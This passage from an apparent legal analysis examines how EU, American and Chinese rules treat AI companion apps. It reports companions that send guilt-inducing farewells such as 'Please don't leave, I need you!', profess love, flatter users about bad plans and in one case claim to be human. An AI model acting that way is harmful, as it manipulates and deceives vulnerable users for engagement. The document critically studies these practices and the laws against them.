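Some lonely users qualify on other grounds. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so lasting depression might count. Older people qualify if the app exploits a decline in their ability to recognise what it is doing. The strongest cases involve children, by which the Commission means everyone under 18, so none of Chen and Hiniker's participants would count. The Commission considers children especially likely to become attached to AI systems. One of its examples, which could describe many companion apps, is a human-like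 system that simulates emotional responses to children, fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long they stay and distorts their idea of relationships. The Commission recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain, and thinks that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. A company that sends a fourteen-year-old a guilt-inducing farewell every night runs a much greater legal risk than one that sends the same message to an adult.

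### One evening and ten extra minutes

Suppose that an adult in the EU knows she is talking to an AI and belongs to none of the groups in Article 5(1)(b), and that a message keeps her chatting ten minutes longer than she meant to. The ten-minute figure favors critics of the apps, because the guilt-inducing farewell delayed people by only 26 seconds on average. The table applies each condition of Article 5(1)(a) to the four specimen messages.

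| Message | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Behaviour materially distorted | Informed decision impaired | Would otherwise have acted differently | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing affection | Probably not, since she asked for it | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Claim of missing the user | Perhaps, if she believes it or feels obliged to answer | No | Hardly | Perhaps | No |
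| Guilt-inducing farewell | Probably | Unlikely, as the effect is minor | Doubtful, if she sees through it | Yes | No |
| Flattery | Yes, if the praise is false and she believes it | Unlikely, if she only chats for longer | Yes, about her plan | Yes | Not unless she acts on the plan |

A company would not break the ban in this case, because losing ten minutes is not a significant harm. Repetition would not easily make it one either. De Freitas and colleagues' audit suggests she would get roughly two guilt-inducing farewells a month. Even if each one kept her for ten minutes, she would lose only about four hours a year.

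Flattery is the exception, because a single compliment can do great damage if it encourages a sufficiently dangerous plan. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits its users' weaknesses and leads them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the company should have expected some users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and did nothing to prevent it, the ban applies even though nobody intended the harm. A chatbot that tells a user she is right to stop taking her heart medication is similar. The harm depends on what she does next, regardless of how long the conversation lasted.

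### Eight months of dependence

Now suppose the app has sent her such messages for eight months. She has twice tried to leave and gone back. She sleeps badly and no longer sees her friends, and her doctor is treating her for depression. That is significant harm on any reading, so the last column now concerns whether the messages caused it.

| Message | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Behaviour materially distorted | Informed decision impaired | Would otherwise have acted differently | Caused the harm |
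|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing affection | Perhaps, if the company uses it to create dependence | Plausible | Doubtful, unless she mistakes it for loyalty | Hard to show, as she may simply enjoy it | Hard to show for affection alone |
| Claim of missing the user | Yes, if the messages are frequent or reproachful | Plausible | Doubtful, unless she believes them | Plausible, if they keep bringing her back | Plausible as one cause among several |
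| Guilt-inducing farewell | Yes | Plausible | Yes if the recital guides the court, otherwise disputed | Plausible, since she tried to leave | Plausible, if the pleas brought her back |
| Flattery | Yes, if it is habitual and the company did little about it | Yes, if she relies on it for real decisions | Yes | Plausible | Yes, if it encouraged her to drop her friends |

The guilt-inducing farewell is the best candidate for the ban, mainly because her two attempts to leave show that she wanted to go. The company can argue that she went back because she missed a companion that was kind and always available, and the idea of "addictive intimacy" supports that argument.

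An authority would do better to assess the messages together, because Article 5(1)(a) applies to an AI *system* and the European Commission allows for combinations of techniques whose effects add up. Months of affection made the woman care about the companion, notifications brought her back to it, and pleas to stay appeared when she tried to leave. It is more plausible that all of this together made her ill than that any one message did. The ban would probably apply if the company's records also showed that it knew about users in her condition and kept the pleas because they lengthened sessions. It probably would not apply if the app had offered only affection.

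A company could argue that its fixed messages are not a technique of the AI system and so fall outside the ban, even though they are the messages its staff most clearly chose. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate its output. No such inference takes place when ordinary software sends everyone the same "I miss you so much" at six o'clock, or when Character.AI warns a departing user that she will lose "the love we shared". An authority could reply that the company sells the app as one product, and that the notification affects the user only because she knows the companion. The company's argument would not help it under consumer law, which covers sales practices with or without AI.

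### Fines, investigators and the first years of the ban

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is *lower*, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act. A small companion app with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €700,000, while a technology company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million. Authorities must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently when they set the fine, so intent affects the size of the fine even where it doesn't affect whether the company broke the ban.

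Under the amendments of July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for investigating most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises chatbots that belong to the largest online platforms. National authorities generally handle companion apps that run on another company's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file a complaint.

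The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and preserve data about it. For companions, these powers may matter more than the size of the fines, because an investigator could use them to find out whether a company tuned its companion to prolong conversations, or tested several farewells and kept the clingiest. Outsiders can rarely find this out. The AI Office can also accept binding promises from a company instead of fining it, which might be the quickest way to stop companions from pleading with users to stay.

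The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced enforcement of Article 5, and described responsibility for it as scattered among many national authorities. The lack of cases does not show that companion apps comply. An authority has to prove every condition, including a causal link that depends on events in a user's private life, and it can act under consumer law instead without proving significant harm.

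The Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but left the wording on manipulation and vulnerability unchanged. Under the new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, a company may not market a system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against it. These bans do not depend on the word "purposefully", so if a ban on guilt-inducing farewells were worded the same way, authorities would not have to argue about whether a plea that emerged from training had a purpose.

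## What the Article 50 disclosure duty does and does not excuse

A company can break the AI Act's disclosure duty without harming anyone. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious (European Commission, *Article 50*). The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the duty and list AI companions among the systems covered.

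A company breaches the Article 50 duty if it doesn't tell users that its companion is an AI, even if the companion only wishes them a good night's sleep, but a company that does tell them can comply in full while its companion pleads with every user to stay. Whether the notice helps a company accused of manipulation depends on what information it contains.

### Who must tell users, and how

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. It applies even if the product is free or the company is outside the EU. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is a provider. It has to make sure that users see a notice even when a hobbyist wrote the character, because only writing a character for the app doesn't make the hobbyist a provider.

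The notice must say explicitly that the other party is artificial. The European Commission lets companies choose the form, such as a banner, a greeting or a permanent badge, but users must be able to notice and understand it by the time the first interaction begins. The Commission doesn't accept a clause in the terms of service, a general statement that a website uses AI, the word "assistant" on its own or a statement that the system uses language models. It recommends putting the notice near the box where users type. Character.AI uses that spot to warn users that everything its characters say is made up, but such a warning satisfies the duty only if it also says that an AI is writing, because a human could make things up too.

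The duty can cover an interaction that the AI starts, such as an AI-written "I miss you so much" sent to somebody's phone. It probably doesn't cover fixed text that ordinary software sends on a timer, for the same reason that such text may escape the manipulation ban. If a service mixes messages from people and AI systems, the company must identify the AI's messages unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. An app like Linky, where both kinds arrive side by side, would have to label them more clearly.

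The Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about what it is. If a chatbot assured an elderly man in the EU today that it was a real woman, as Meta's did, the company could not defend itself by pointing to a notice he had seen weeks earlier.

### When an AI is obvious

A company doesn't have to tell users they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The company has to work out who is likely to use its system, including people it didn't have in mind, and then ask what an average member of that audience would realise. The European Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or computer-controlled characters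 in a single-player video game. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify.

Providers of AI companion apps can't safely rely on the exception for obvious AI, even though most people who install an app sold as an AI companion would probably say that it is obviously an AI. The Commission rules out the exception for systems open to the general public if users may include children, older people or others for whom the interaction is less obvious. This is stricter than the article, which refers to a reasonably well-informed person. A court might disagree with the Commission, since someone who pays for an "AI girlfriend" is hardly less aware that it is an AI than someone playing a single-player game. But a notice costs so little that few companies would have reason to argue the point in court.

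Even if a company showed that its companion was obviously an AI, that would not show that users could resist what it wrote. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which deal with the manipulation ban, discusses *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. An average consumer can therefore find it obvious that a companion is an AI and still be manipulated by it.

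### Reminders for people who become attached

The European Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, although elsewhere it refers to at least one at the start of a session. It thinks periodic reminders "are likely to be necessary" in riskier situations, but doesn't say how often. These include conversations where users may form emotional attachments or dependencies, as with AI companions, and conversations with children, people in distress, or people seeking advice about health or money. A general assistant that regularly consoles somebody after a divorce might therefore have to give reminders too.

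These reminders are meant to keep users aware that they are dealing with an AI. That helps someone who has begun to suspect that a person is writing, but few users become attached to a chatbot because they have forgotten it is an AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo made this objection to the American reminder rules. The Commission itself worries about "banner blindness", people's habit of ignoring notices they see too often, and asks companies to keep disclosures proportionate.

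The think tank interface, in its *Position Statement* for the consultation on the guidelines, had called disclosure a useful first step but urged the Commission to acknowledge that it has limits as a standalone safeguard. For users at risk of dependence, the Commission's answer was mainly more disclosure. This would make more sense if the reminders included something users didn't already know, such as that the companion may ask them to stay and that the company earns more when they do.

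Article 50(1) requires only that the presence of an AI be made clear, so a court would probably not use the guidelines to make companies regularly explain their business model to users. One passage could be cited in support of such a requirement. In it, the Commission objects to notices that describe only the underlying technology and leave out what the system does, the fact that it is artificial and any implications for users. A companion's tendency to plead with users who try to leave is one such implication, but the passage is about how to make the presence of an AI clear.

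### Why a notice doesn't make a companion lawful

The legislators anticipated that companies might use disclosure as a general defence. *Recital 137*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, states that complying with the transparency obligations should not be taken to mean that a system is lawful under the AI Act or any other law. The European Commission repeats this in its guidelines and adds that a system subject to Article 50 may also fall under the bans in Article 5. Its example is emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally prohibits even when the employer tells staff that an AI system is reading their emotions.

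A notice that a companion is an AI covers even less of what its user may need to know, because it leaves out whether the companion has the feelings it expresses and why it writes what it does. Article 50(1) would require Replika's owners to display prominently that users are talking to an AI, which nearly all of them already know, but the owners could leave on a subpage the statement that the companion is not sentient. Other laws might require more disclosure.

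### Three readings of what disclosure proves

Under Recital 137, telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't make manipulation lawful. The recital doesn't explain how much weight an authority should give that notice when applying the conditions of the ban.

On the narrowest reading, disclosure answers only the charge that the company passed its AI off as a person, not charges about feigned love, false praise or pleading. This reading fits the wording of Article 50(1) and recital 137 well, but it leaves out that people interpret a message partly based on who they think wrote it. Someone who knows her companion is an AI may be less inclined to believe that it spent the day waiting for her, and in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt less heard when they thought an AI had written the reply.

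A company would prefer the broader reading, in which disclosure is also evidence that the user's choice was not impaired. There is support for this in the European Commission's guidelines on the manipulation ban. The Commission describes visible labels as a "mitigating measure" that reduces the risk of distorting people's beliefs and behaviour, and says the ban may apply to deceptive chatbots "in particular" where there is no visible disclosure. The strongest support is its suggestion that compliance with relevant legislation will in many cases indicate that a practice isn't purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

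That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with recital 137 if the relevant legislation includes Article 50. The recital should carry more weight, because the EU's legislators adopted it with the Act, whereas the guidelines are only the Commission's view of what the Act means. But a modest version of the broader reading is still compatible with the recital. Complying with the disclosure duty does not show that a practice falls outside the ban, though an authority can take into account what the user knew. The Commission explains that the duty exists partly to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI, so it would be odd to assume that disclosure cannot affect either.

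Disclosure may still have little effect. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on advice about quarrels, labelling replies as AI-written made no significant difference to how far flattery swayed people. The European Commission's account of an informed decision also holds that a person should understand how the system might affect her behaviour, which the statement "You are interacting with an AI system" doesn't explain.

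The third reading, that disclosure is irrelevant to pressure, is only slightly too strong. A user who stays because leaving feels cruel needn't be mistaken about anything, and according to recital 29, people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it. But someone who is sure that nobody will be hurt may find it easier to leave, and knowing that her companion is an AI may help her to be sure. The farewell experiments can't show how much it helps. A notice may therefore weaken pressure, but proof that a user read it doesn't show that she could resist.

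An authority can use different readings in different cases. The table uses the reading that suits each accusation, assuming that the user saw and understood the notice.

| Accusation against the company | What the notice proves |
|---|---|
| The companion posed as a human. | She knew otherwise, unless the companion later persuaded her that it was human. |
| The companion made her believe that it loved her. | Little, since she may think that an AI can love. |
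| The companion praised a bad plan, and she believed it. | Almost nothing, since the notice doesn't mention the plan or the AI's habit of agreeing. |
| The company hid its reasons for keeping her in the conversation. | Nothing about those reasons. |
| The companion made her feel too guilty to leave. | She knew what was pleading with her, but not that she could resist it. |

### "I really do love you"

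A companion can tell its user "I really do love you" without denying that it is an AI. The notice identifies the speaker and the declaration describes its feelings, so a user can consistently believe both. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants came close to believing both. The declaration therefore doesn't by itself break the disclosure duty, even if it is false.

Two companions in Chen and Hiniker's study described a business trip and a childhood. Such human life stories conflict with the notice much more directly, because an AI has no childhood and doesn't travel with colleagues. If a user appeared to take such a story seriously, the European Commission would expect the system to make clear that it was an AI. In a role-play the user set up herself, a permanent badge might be enough, without interrupting the story.

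If the user asks, "Do you really love me?", the question is arguably about the system's nature and so calls for disclosure. But the companion could answer, "I'm an AI, and I really do love you." This would satisfy the disclosure duty and might make the declaration more convincing, because admitting to being an AI sounds honest. A user who had taken the earlier endearments as part of a romance might well take this one as a sincere report.

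A companion's loving persona undercuts the purpose of the notice more than its literal meaning. The Commission wants people to adjust how far they trust a system once they know it is an AI, but a companion that professes love invites them to trust it as they would a partner. If a user asks it whether to lend her savings to a friend, she has been told that the advice comes from an AI but may weigh it as if it came from someone devoted to her.

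An authority applying the manipulation ban could consider the notice and the persona together. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission draws on consumer law, including the 2013 judgment *Trento Sviluppo*, for the principle that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. That argument would fit well where an accurate AI notice appears alongside repeated false assurances from the companion. The authority would still need to show that the assurances misled the user and led to significant harm, and it could not infer either from the companion's use of the word "love".

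### A labelled companion that pleads

Suppose the company has done everything Article 50 requires for the woman discussed earlier, who has used a companion for eight months, has twice tried to leave and is now being treated for depression. Every session starts with "You are interacting with an AI system", a badge stays beside the text box, and the companion says it is an AI whenever she asks. When she says goodnight, it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

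The company has complied with the disclosure duty, since nothing in the plea suggests that a human wrote it. An authority would have to rely on the manipulation ban and prove all its conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the ban's threshold high and some of its conditions highly subjective, so the outcome would be hard to predict even with good evidence.

The company would cite its notices as proof that she made an informed decision to stay. The notices show that she didn't stay up because she mistook the AI for a person, but not that she understood why the plea appeared whenever she tried to leave, or that she could ignore it. The AI's claim to exist solely for her could also mislead her about whose interests the product serves, and the notices don't correct that.

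The notices might even help the authority. If she opened the app every evening, she saw the opening message about 240 times in eight months, and she still went back after both attempts to leave. The company would struggle to argue that one more reminder would have protected her. This doesn't prove that she couldn't resist, because she may have returned because she enjoyed the conversation. But the authority could ask why the company kept telling her she was talking to an AI, which she already knew, and did nothing about the pleas.

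That question matters because companies are supposed to take suitable precautions against serious harm they can foresee. A notice is a suitable precaution against people mistaking an AI for a human, but the obvious precaution against guilt-inducing farewells is to stop the companion from sending them. Flourish's record in the audit of farewell messages suggests that a company can do this and still offer a companion.

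A fuller notice would improve the company's position somewhat if it explained that the companion may plead with users, that the plea is not evidence of suffering, and that the company benefits from longer conversations. A setting to turn off the pleas would be better still, because users who find them hard to resist need relief from them more than an explanation. Article 50 requires neither the fuller notice nor the setting.

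If the same companion had kept her for only one extra half-hour, the company would almost certainly have broken neither rule, because it would have complied with the disclosure duty and the plea would have caused no significant harm. The philosophers could still object that the labelled plea makes people feel guilty about something that wrongs nobody.

### Fines for the two breaches

The maximum fine for breaking the disclosure duty is less than half the maximum for breaking the manipulation ban. The table applies the limits in the European Commission's two sets of guidelines to the two companies from the earlier discussion of fines.

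| | Disclosure duty, Article 50(1) | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for most companies | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Small company with a turnover of €10 million | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Large company with a turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €700 million |

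Under both rules, small and medium-sized businesses face whichever limit is lower. Besides intent and negligence, authorities consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated. A company whose disclosure banner briefly disappeared because of a software update would therefore expect a smaller fine than one that designed its companion chatbot to deny being an AI.

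Many companies may be more likely to face the smaller fine. An investigator can check for a notice by opening the app, whereas a manipulation case may require months of chat records and medical evidence. According to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement, and companies had no grace period for telling users they were dealing with an AI, even for apps already on sale.

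A single act can break both the disclosure duty and the manipulation ban. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission gives the example of an unlabelled deepfake, which may also count as a deceptive technique, and reminds authorities that they may not punish someone twice for the same conduct. An AI companion that posed as a human to get money out of a lonely user would raise the same issue. If the company had simply left out the AI notice, and its companion also pleaded with users every night, those would look more like two separate breaches, and the company could probably be fined for each.

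## How other laws treat simulated feelings, guilt and flattery

The AI Act requires companies to tell users that a companion is an AI, but it bans pleading with users only if this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Legislators in the United States and China also began with disclosure rules, and several have since restricted what a companion may write without requiring proof of harm. EU consumer law, which predates all of these rules, can apply to guilt-tripping without a test of significant harm.

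### From reminders to conduct in California

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is mainly a notice law. Its enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to say that a companion is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows a user is under 18, it must always tell them that they are dealing with an AI, and at least every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

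Apart from rules on suicide and sexual content, the law doesn't regulate what a companion says. A company would still comply if its companion begged a fourteen-year-old to stay and the app reminded her to take a break a minute later.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 243 included a duty to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025). Later amendments narrowed the bill significantly (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 243*, 2025), and the enacted text does not include that duty.

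A year later much of it came back, for children only. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, bears the name of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of output. They include:

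- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return frequently
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in her
- encouraging her to rely on the companion for emotional support
- asking for purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context"

Notifications must also be off by default, and only a parent can turn them on. This rule deals with "I miss you so much. Where have you been?" more simply than the AI Act does, because it applies whether a language model or a timer produced the message.

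Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminders and replaces them with a notice that the company must repeat "periodically". The deletion has no start date of its own, so it appears to take effect in January 2027, which would leave California with neither rule for the six months before the replacement starts.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York also moved from requiring notices to restricting conduct, but it did so faster and went further. Since November 2025, its companion law has required notices to users of all ages at the start of a session and every three hours, as the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* explains. On 28 October 2026, Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and restricts the conduct itself for users under 18.

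The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. Some concern suicide, sexual material and secrecy. Others describe ordinary companion behaviour, such as suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, making emotional appeals, and engaging in "flattery or sycophancy". All four specimen messages fall under at least one of these. "You're the most important person in my life" implies a relationship, the notification and the guilt-inducing farewell both express emotions, and "That's a brilliant plan" is flattery if the plan is bad. The state doesn't have to show that the child believed the messages, stayed longer or came to harm, and telling her that she is talking to an AI is no defence.

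The word "guilt" does not appear in the statute, but guilt was part of the argument for passing it. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, exploiting the users' attachment and making them feel guilty so that they stay longer. The sponsor's argument is a form of the pressure view, and it fits a ban that doesn't depend on users holding a false belief.

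The curiosity hook is harder to classify. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses only a wish and claims no relationship, yet it kept people talking longer than any other tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested. New York's attorney general can add features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, which might cover a hook when the chatbot has nothing more to say. California's clause on discouraging breaks fits the hook better. New York's wording on flattery is broader. A flat "you did nothing wrong" is sycophancy but hardly "excessive praise", and Cheng and colleagues found that approval sways people just as much in a neutral tone.

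The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured users sue. The final law dropped both provisions. But it restricts flattery more broadly than the first version, which did so only where a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law applies to features that produce a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, so one such output might be enough. In California, a company can argue in its defense that it took reasonable measures, but New York's text includes no such defense.

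### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules protect adults too. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five government bodies led by the internet regulator published them in April 2026, citing emotional dependency among the risks. They took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that they cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" but not customer service, work assistance, education or research. The rules also deal with services that cater excessively to their users, which is close to sycophancy.

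Companies must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. New York's notice law also requires companies to interrupt adults during long sessions, but only to remind them that they are talking to an AI. To detect distress, a company has to monitor intimate conversations. The rules also give users control over their personal data, but a user can't easily avoid this monitoring and still have a companion that detects her distress.

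The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the rules partly to the American lawsuits against Character.AI, which Chinese policy discussions frequently cite. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body listed addiction to human-like AI among the technology's risks.

According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, the draft rules would require a pop-up telling the user that the content is AI-generated when she first uses the service, when she logs back in, after two hours of continuous use, and whenever the company detects signs of over-reliance. The last reminder depends on how she uses the service rather than on a timer, but it still tells her something she already knows.

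Another article of the draft required emotional companion services to offer a convenient way to leave, barred them from obstructing users who wanted to go, and required them to stop promptly when a user asked by button or keyword. This rule can be applied with almost no theory of manipulation. It doesn't restrict a companion from saying "You're the most important person in my life", but "Please don't leave" would be very difficult to defend under it.

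### The farewell as undue influence

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. Instead of significant harm, it requires that the practice be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken, such as buying, paying for or keeping a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets the term broadly to include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, spending ten more minutes with an AI companion could count as a transactional decision.

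A company misleads consumers if it gives false information or presents its product deceptively. SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, studied AI companions with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. It argues that companies may mislead consumers when they advertise a product as having a soul, a mind or understanding, and gives the example of Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive". The argument is good against advertisements but weaker against a companion's own endearments, because an average consumer who has read an AI notice may take them as part of a romance.

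The prohibition on aggressive practices is more promising for the guilt-inducing farewell. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct through harassment, coercion or undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. To count as undue influence, a farewell such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" has to meet each part of that definition.

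The company has almost no power over a user on the first evening. After a year, it controls a companion she loves and the companion's memory of their conversations, and she can't take either to a competitor. A court could well call that a position of power, though it would be extending a concept that fits creditors and their debtors more naturally.

The Court of Justice held in *Orange Polska* (2019) that a courier does not exert undue influence merely by waiting while a customer signs a contract, but that he may if he warns her that delay will mean worse terms. The trader has to do something that puts pressure on the customer's will. An AI companion that only says it enjoyed the evening is like the courier who waits, but one that begs the user to stay when they say goodbye is applying pressure.

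*A significant effect on an informed decision.* The word "informed" raises the same problem here as in the AI Act, since a user may understand everything and still give in. The directive protects her somewhat better because its main test is freedom of choice *or conduct*. The effect is harder to prove, however. In the farewell experiment, the average participant left within a minute of reading this plea, which suggests that it doesn't significantly impair the freedom of an average consumer who is new to the chatbot.

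Cancelling a subscription is certainly a transactional decision, and staying in a chat for ten minutes may be one. The Nomi companion that said it "would miss you deeply" was answering a user who was about to unsubscribe, so an authority would do better to start with that case than with an ordinary goodnight. Character.AI's deletion screen, which mentions the "love we shared", is another possible starting point, even if no AI wrote it.

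A single plea at bedtime would therefore probably not be undue influence, but repeated pleas to an attached customer who is trying to cancel quite possibly would be. The case against a company is easier to make if its conduct foreseeably affects a vulnerable group, because the test is then the effect on an average member of that group. The directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. As SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique notes, the Commission's guidance treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", which could cover loneliness more easily than the AI Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does.

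The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including one form of guilt-tripping. A trader may not explicitly tell a consumer that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy, even if that is true. The ban doesn't literally cover an AI companion that begs a user to stay, since the companion has no job and may not be selling anything at that moment. But it shows that EU legislators already regarded some appeals to pity as unfair even when no one is deceived or harmed.

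### The Digital Fairness Act

SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique nevertheless considers the directive outdated. It argues that the "average consumer" is a poor model of someone using a platform that knows far more than she does, and that the directive doesn't properly cover manipulative design. National authorities also enforce the directive separately.

The Commission plans to respond with a Digital Fairness Act. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

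BEUC has long asked for "fairness by design" and for rules requiring companies to prove their practices are fair, since consumers can't see inside the product. Such a burden of proof would matter a great deal for AI companions, because only the company knows why a companion's messages include a plea. The clinic's report for BEUC also calls for clearer information in the interface and bans on addictive features, exploitative personalisation and AI systems that pose as licensed professionals. A ban on addictive features would still need a definition that distinguishes pleas from enjoyable conversation, which some users also find hard to give up.

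### Replika, the FTC and the American states

American consumer law is structured similarly but has so far produced little on AI companions. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika. They alleged that its advertising was deceptive and that its design encouraged emotional dependence.

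The FTC can act against deceptive practices without proving injury, but to call a practice *unfair* it must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", could be deceptive. The FTC would more naturally challenge a guilt-inducing farewell as unfair, but Replika could reply that a user who knows it is an AI can avoid the injury by closing the app.

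No FTC case against Replika appears to have followed. In September 2025, the agency sent orders to seven companies with companion products, but Replika's owner was not among them. The Italian data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million in May 2025 for lacking a legal basis to process users' data and for checking ages poorly, not for anything the companion wrote.

The states have been more active. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including Replika's maker, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states accuse its chatbots of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI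 says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the cases reach judgment, a court may have to decide whether pretended compassion can deceive customers who know they are talking to an AI.

### Speech, vagueness and who is left out

In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest by narrow means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used this argument against an early version of California's SB 243 that would have barred chatbots from encouraging more engagement. According to the state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting all users, "especially adults".

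One reply to the free-speech objection is that sellers have never been free to mislead or bully customers. Another is that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. Neither reply justifies every clause. New York's ban on "personal opinions" would cover a chatbot that tells a sixteen-year-old which of two novels it prefers, and it is hard to see a compelling interest in preventing that. California's list is narrower and would probably hold up better in court.

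The fairest complaint about New York's law is that it is vague. The trade group CCIA (2026) called the phrase about simulating companionship open-ended and subjective when it asked the governor to veto the bill. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum raises cases that should worry supporters too. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law also restricts the use of personal information from an earlier session, so if a child mentioned her peanut allergy one day, a chatbot might not be allowed to warn her about a chocolate bar the next.

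Courts apply words like "unfair" and "misleading" every day with the help of decades of case law, but they don't have that guidance for "flattery". Supporters can rightly answer that regulations will clarify the terms. Still, a narrower rule against discouraging a child who wants to leave would be much easier to follow, though it would give up some protection.

The Business Council of New York State raised a different objection to an earlier version of the bill. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, it objected to strict liability for "non-deceptive conduct" and asked the state to give its notice law time to work. This assumes that only deception needs a remedy, but on the pressure view, non-deceptive conduct can need one too.

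Restrictions can also hurt people who are already attached to a companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, the share of negative posts on its Reddit forum nearly tripled. In January a New York teenager may find that her companion no longer says it loves her or remembers last week. Adults may lose these features too, because a company can't offer them to anyone until it has checked her age, and it can't just take her word that she is over 18. Supporters can reply that an adult need only pass the check, and that the law requires at least one method that avoids official identification or keeps her anonymous to the company. Teenagers can't get the features back this way, and the law has no provision for easing them out of a relationship.

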